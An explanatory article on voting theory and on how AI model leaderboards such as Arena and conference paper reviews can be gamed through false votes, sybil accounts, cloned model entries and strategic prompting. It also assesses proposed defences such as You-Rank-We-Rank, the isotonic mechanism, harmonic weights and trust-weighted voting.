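In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards false votes. Their theorem covers rules that choose exactly one winner from three or more candidates, without using chance, when voters may rank the candidates in any order. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

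- One particular voter always gets his or her favourite, whatever everyone else wants.
- At least one candidate can never win.
- In at least one situation, a voter gets a better result by misreporting his or her preferences.

Few elections could accept a dictator or a candidate who can't win, so most have to tolerate some false votes. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh give an example with three voters who each name one candidate. One votes for a and another for b. The third voter likes c best and a least. An honest vote for c would produce a three-way tie, which a would win because the rule breaks ties alphabetically. The third voter can make b win instead by voting for b.

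Majority voting between two candidates gives nobody a reason to lie. Arena's leaderboard lacks this protection even though each battle offers only two answers, because each vote also affects the ranking of hundreds of models. Having voters judge single pairs instead of submitting full rankings doesn't help either, because Gibbard proved a more general theorem that covers other kinds of ballot.

Randomising the rule doesn't help much either. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a randomised rule that never rewards false votes must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one person's vote or allow only two possible winners. For example, a leaderboard could draw two models at random and let the majority decide which ranks first, but with 427 models, the best one would be in the draw only 0.5% of the time.

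The theorem shows that opportunities for false votes exist, but not how common they are or how many votes a manipulator needs. A rule could still make manipulation rare or difficult. The theorem also doesn't cover clones, which help a developer without any false votes.

Some voting rules make it hard to find a false vote that helps the voter. Conitzer and Walsh report that finding one is NP-hard under instant-runoff voting, even for someone who knows all the other votes. The Borda count, which Bradley–Terry leaderboards resemble, lacks this protection because a simple algorithm can quickly find a ballot that makes a chosen candidate win, if one exists.

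### When false identities are free

A second limit concerns sybils. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, looked for rules under which nobody ever gains by casting extra votes under false names or by staying away. The rules could use chance but had to treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. Every rule that meets these conditions works as follows:

1. With some fixed probability, it ignores the votes and picks a winner at random.
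2. Otherwise, it draws two candidates at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that candidate wins. If not, a coin flip decides.

*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) points out that even if 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A and B each have a 50% chance of winning. On a leaderboard with 427 models and some disagreement about every pair, the votes would have no effect, and each model would come first with a probability of 1/427.

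Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, considered manipulators who can only repeat their own ballot. If repeating a ballot must never help the voter, and voting must never hurt them, then any number of identical ballots must count the same as one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti proved that no rule can meet both conditions and treat all candidates alike without using chance.

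These results assume that extra identities cost nothing, and they demand a guarantee for every possible set of votes. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, dropped the first assumption. For two candidates who each have at least one vote, their best rule gives the leader a winning probability of

P = min(1, ½ + c · d)

Here d is the leader's margin in votes, and c is the cost of an extra vote divided by what the voter gains if their candidate wins. Each extra vote raises the candidate's probability of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. Chance affects the result only when d is below 1/(2c). In a large election d will usually be above that, and the majority's choice will win.

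The rule works much less well when accounts are cheap and the stakes are high. If an account costs $1 and a trader stands to win $100,000, c is 0.00001, and the outcome depends partly on chance whenever the margin is below 50,000 votes. Supporters who share the cost are a bigger problem. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that resists such groups, but in very large elections, when c is 0.1 and between a third and two-thirds of voters prefer A, it picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time.

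Organisers could also check only some voters' identities, after the vote. If A leads B by 600 votes to 400, the organisers using Conitzer and Yokoo's method ask 401 of A's voters for proof of identity. A manipulator can answer for only one of his or her accounts. The organisers remove any accounts that don't answer, recount, and repeat the process until the winner has more verified votes than the loser has in total. This saves little work in a close contest, because at 5,100 votes to 4,900 the organisers would have to check almost half of all voters.

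### Letting developers rank their own models

Hays and colleagues designed a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank to stop developers from gaining by entering clones. It adds two steps to the usual calculation:

1. Each developer ranks its own models.
2. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes as usual.
3. The site lowers each model's score to the lowest fitted score among that model and all the models its developer ranked above it.
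4. The site sorts all models by their corrected scores.

For example, a developer enters two clones, X and Y, each with a true strength of 1,500 Elo points, and ranks X first. By luck, one scores 1,505 and the other 1,495.

| | Score of X | Score of Y | Best score under the usual rule | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is lucky | 1,505 | 1,495 | 1,505 | 1,505 |
| Y is lucky | 1,495 | 1,505 | 1,505 | 1,495 |
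| Average | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,505 | 1,500 |

The developer has to choose a favourite before the votes come in, and the favourite always has the developer's best corrected score. The second clone therefore doesn't improve that score, and the site doesn't need to know which models are clones. In the earlier example, ten copies raised a model's chance of beating a stronger rival from 8% to 57%. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, that chance would stay at about 8%.

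Clones can still help a little by changing other models' scores. Hays and colleagues state that a developer's gain from anything other than entering each model once is at most proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. Four times as many votes would halve this limit. The formal proof also requires a large number of models, and it doesn't show how large the gain could be on a real leaderboard.

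In simulations based on Arena's scores, developers gained almost nothing on average by adding up to five clones under You-Rank-We-Rank, even on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models. Some models in the middle of the ranking still rose by about two places. When developers ranked their own models correctly, the final order was closer to the true one than under the usual rule, often with dozens fewer pairs of models in the wrong order.

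Developers may not know which of their models is best, so Hays and colleagues also added random errors to the developers' rankings. The new rule stayed more accurate in most of these tests. It lost its advantage when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models. That is a small share of all pairs, because 300 models form almost 45,000 pairs, and 300 errors affect fewer than 1% of them.

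A developer can also have a reason to lie about how its own models rank. For example, a company might have a strong closed model and a slightly weaker one with public weights. It has no chance of leading the whole table but could come first among models with public weights. If it truthfully ranks the closed model first, an unluckily low score for that model will lower the other model's score too. Ranking the public-weights model first avoids this risk.

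Hays and colleagues offer two variants that reduce the damage from wrong rankings. One applies the correction separately within each leaderboard, which removes the reason to lie in this example but could put the same two models in a different order on different leaderboards. The other applies a developer's ranking only when the models' confidence intervals overlap, so enough votes will override a wrong ranking.

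Neither variant accounts for when models are entered. The proofs assume that developers enter all their models at once, but on Arena they add models throughout the year. A developer could enter one clone, see its score, and then enter another and rank it above the first, with each new favourite getting another chance at a lucky score. The rule also doesn't address strategic voting, and the proofs assume that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they don't cover attacks that exploit departures from it.

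You-Rank-We-Rank is a proposal from March 2026, and Arena doesn't appear to have adopted it.

### Authors who rank their own papers

Conferences have tried a similar idea. Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed the isotonic mechanism in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021). Authors with several submissions rank them by quality. The software then finds adjusted scores r that follow the author's order and stay as close as possible to the reviewers' scores y:

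minimise Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)², with r highest for the paper ranked first and never rising further down the ranking

In an example from *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reviewers score an author's four papers 8, 7, 4 and 3. The author agrees about the best and worst papers but thinks the third is better than the second. The mechanism gives those two papers the average of their scores, 5.5, while You-Rank-We-Rank would give them both 4.

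Averaging makes better use of the reviewers' scores, but it would not fully remove the benefit of cloning. In the example with X and Y, both would score 1,500 when Y was lucky, while X would keep its 1,505 when it was lucky. The developer's best score would average 1,502.5, so half the gain from cloning would remain.

Su proved that authors do best by ranking their papers honestly if their benefit from each paper is a convex function of its score, meaning each additional point is worth at least as much as the one before. That assumption is doubtful for an author who mainly wants papers accepted. If the threshold is 5.5 and the reviewers give an author's better paper 7 and the weaker one 4, an honest ranking gets one paper in. Reversing the order gives both papers the average, 5.5, and both get in. The author would have to guess the scores in advance, but often has a fair idea of which paper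 is safe.

At ICML 2023, 1,342 authors ranked their own submissions, 2,592 papers in all, after the organisers told them that the rankings would not affect decisions. Before the authors replied to reviews, the papers they ranked first averaged 4.80 on a ten-point scale, and those they ranked last averaged 4.50. For 42% of these authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as high as the top-ranked one.

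To test the mechanism, Su and colleagues used authors' rankings to adjust one randomly chosen review score per paper, then compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjusted scores were closer to that average than the original ones, especially for authors with many papers. The rankings therefore help predict what other reviewers will say, but agreement among reviewers is an imperfect measure of quality. Authors might also have ranked their papers less honestly if the rankings had counted towards decisions, since only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking in that case.

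ICML later checked how often the papers had been cited. Authors' rankings of their own submissions predicted citations better than the review scores did. Of the 22 papers in the data with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' top-ranked submissions.

ICML collected rankings again for its 2026 conference, this time as part of the review process. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the rankings only help flag papers that may need more attention from area chairs. Su and colleagues had recommended a similar role because they worried that authors would find ways to manipulate a mechanism that made important decisions.

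The isotonic mechanism mainly reduces noise in honest reviews. If a colluding reviewer gives a weak paper a 9, an honest ranking by the author would lower that score, but a colluding author can rank the weak paper first. The mechanism also can't adjust the scores of a paper whose authors have no other submissions. When a paper has several authors, averaging the scores produced by each author's ranking can give them a reason to lie. Su and colleagues describe two more complicated methods that preserve honesty under certain conditions.

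### Harmonic weights

Fleisig and colleagues defend against extra entries with a variant of the Borda count called the harmonic or Dowdall rule. Each ballot gives one point to the first candidate, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. Moving a rival from second to third place therefore lowers the rival's score by only a sixth of a point.

The earlier election with ten voters shows the difference. Four supporters of A won it by dishonestly moving C above B. Under the harmonic rule, honest ballots give B 7.5 points and A 6.83. The same dishonest ballots lower B's total to 6.83, so A ties with B instead of winning.

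Leaderboard voters don't rank every model, so Fleisig and colleagues adapted the rule. They first rank the models by how many others each one beats in direct comparisons. A win by the model in place r then gets the weight

w = (1 − β) + β/r

and the software fits the Bradley–Terry model to the weighted wins. With β at 0, every win counts equally. With β at 0.75, a win by the top model counts fully, one by the second-placed model counts 0.625, and one by the 50th counts 0.265. Adding weak models that beat a rival therefore does the rival less harm.

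The table shows how far developers could raise a model on the public dataset of 55 models by adding up to ten copies of another model.

| β | Largest gain in places | Average gain in places | Agreement with the usual ranking (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. But the average gain rises slightly, so the rule prevents extreme jumps without making a typical attack less effective. A β of 0.5 slightly lowers both the largest and the average gain. It also changes the honest ranking less than a β of 0.75, which switches the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models even without manipulation.

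The weights also change what the scores mean. If β is 0.75 and the top two models split 1,000 battles evenly, the leader's 500 wins count fully, while the other model's 500 count as 312.5. Those battles alone would suggest an 82-point Elo lead, even though voters liked the two models equally. The model that comes first in the preliminary ranking gets this advantage, so a manipulator would have a strong reason to target that ranking.

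Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in elections, while Nauru, another Pacific island country, uses the harmonic version. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, people in both countries have voted strategically and nominated extra candidates, but these tactics seem far less effective in Nauru. This supports the idea behind harmonic weights, though the countries may differ in other ways that affect how well the tactics work. Voters in both countries also rank candidates on a ballot, whereas the leaderboard version applies one shared set of weights to everyone's votes.

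Fleisig and colleagues proposed harmonic weighting, but no AI leaderboard seems to use it. They tested it only against extra entries and left strategic voting for future work. A simpler rule against entering many similar models at once would stop the most obvious version of the attack without changing anyone's score.

### Equal weight for groups of prompts

In strategic prompting, a model's supporters ask the questions it answers best. To counter this, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages or topics, and giving each group equal weight.

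A model that wins 48% of 9,000 English battles and 60% of 1,000 Hungarian ones has an overall win rate of 49.2%. If supporters add 10,000 Hungarian battles with the same 60% win rate, the overall rate rises to 54.6%. If the two languages had equal weight, the overall rate would be 54% with or without the extra battles.

Equal weights also have drawbacks. The model in this example moves from 49.2% to 54% without any manipulation, because Hungarian now counts as much as English even though it is used much less. Small groups also become attractive targets for false votes. If a leaderboard with 100,000 votes gave equal weight to 40 languages, each vote in a language with only 20 battles would have 125 times its usual influence. Organisers could instead fix each group's weight according to normal use, but they would have to decide what normal use is.

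Manipulators could respond by choosing, within a group, the prompts that suit their model. Fleisig and colleagues did not test the defence on votes. Arena's cap on votes for very common prompts has a similar effect, but it wouldn't stop someone from asking thousands of different questions in Hungarian.

Kernel smoothing avoids the need for fixed groups. Software measures the similarity K between every two combinations of a prompt and an answer. The score of an answer x then depends partly on the models that gave similar answers to similar prompts:

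s(x) = Σ e^θ(z) · K(x,z), added up over all recorded answers z

Here θ(z) is the strength of the model that wrote answer z. The chance that answer x beats answer y is s(x)/(s(x) + s(y)), the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula. A cluster of similar battles raises the scores on both sides, which should make each additional battle less useful to a manipulator. Fleisig and colleagues worked this out only in theory. Computing all the similarities could take a lot of computation, and readers would find the resulting scores harder to understand.

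### Corrupted votes and trusted voters

Statisticians have developed estimators that stay fairly accurate when a small share of the data is corrupt. In a simple version, a leaderboard would divide its voters at random into 21 groups, calculate each model's score in every group, and publish the median. If a manipulator cast thousands of votes from five accounts, those votes would affect at most five groups, and the median would move only a little.

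But with 100 accounts, the manipulator would probably reach every group. The median's standard error is also about 25% larger than the ordinary average's, which is like discarding more than a third of the honest votes. A limit on votes per account offers similar protection without this loss of precision.

More sophisticated estimators also have a limit, because false votes can produce the same record as honest ones. If two models are equally good and 2% of the votes between them are false votes for one side, that side wins 51% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a lead of seven Elo points, the gap between the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. An honest seven-point lead would produce the same win rate. Corruption-tolerant estimators are therefore better at stopping large, implausible jumps than at protecting a narrow lead. No major AI leaderboard is known to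 use one.

Trust-weighted voting uses links between people to limit fake accounts (sybils). Their creator can easily link them to one another but has more trouble persuading strangers to link to them. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a method in which the organisers start with accounts they trust. They exclude any account whose links to the trusted ones all pass through a single other account, and repeat this until none remain. If they fear that up to k people are working together, they exclude accounts connected to the trusted ones only through k or fewer others.

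SumUp, a system for counting votes on online content, limits votes instead of excluding accounts. It treats links between users as pipes with limited capacity and counts only the votes that can flow through them to a trusted collector. A manipulator with 1,000 fake accounts and three links to honest users would have roughly three fake votes counted.

Both methods would exclude or discount honest people with few connections, which conflicts with Arena's aim of letting anyone vote. Arena also has no network of friendships or professional ties among its voters, so it would first have to build one and persuade casual users to join. Conferences already have such a network in their co-authorship records. It could help them spot isolated fake reviewers, but it would be less useful against collusion rings, whose members are often real researchers with many genuine co-authors.
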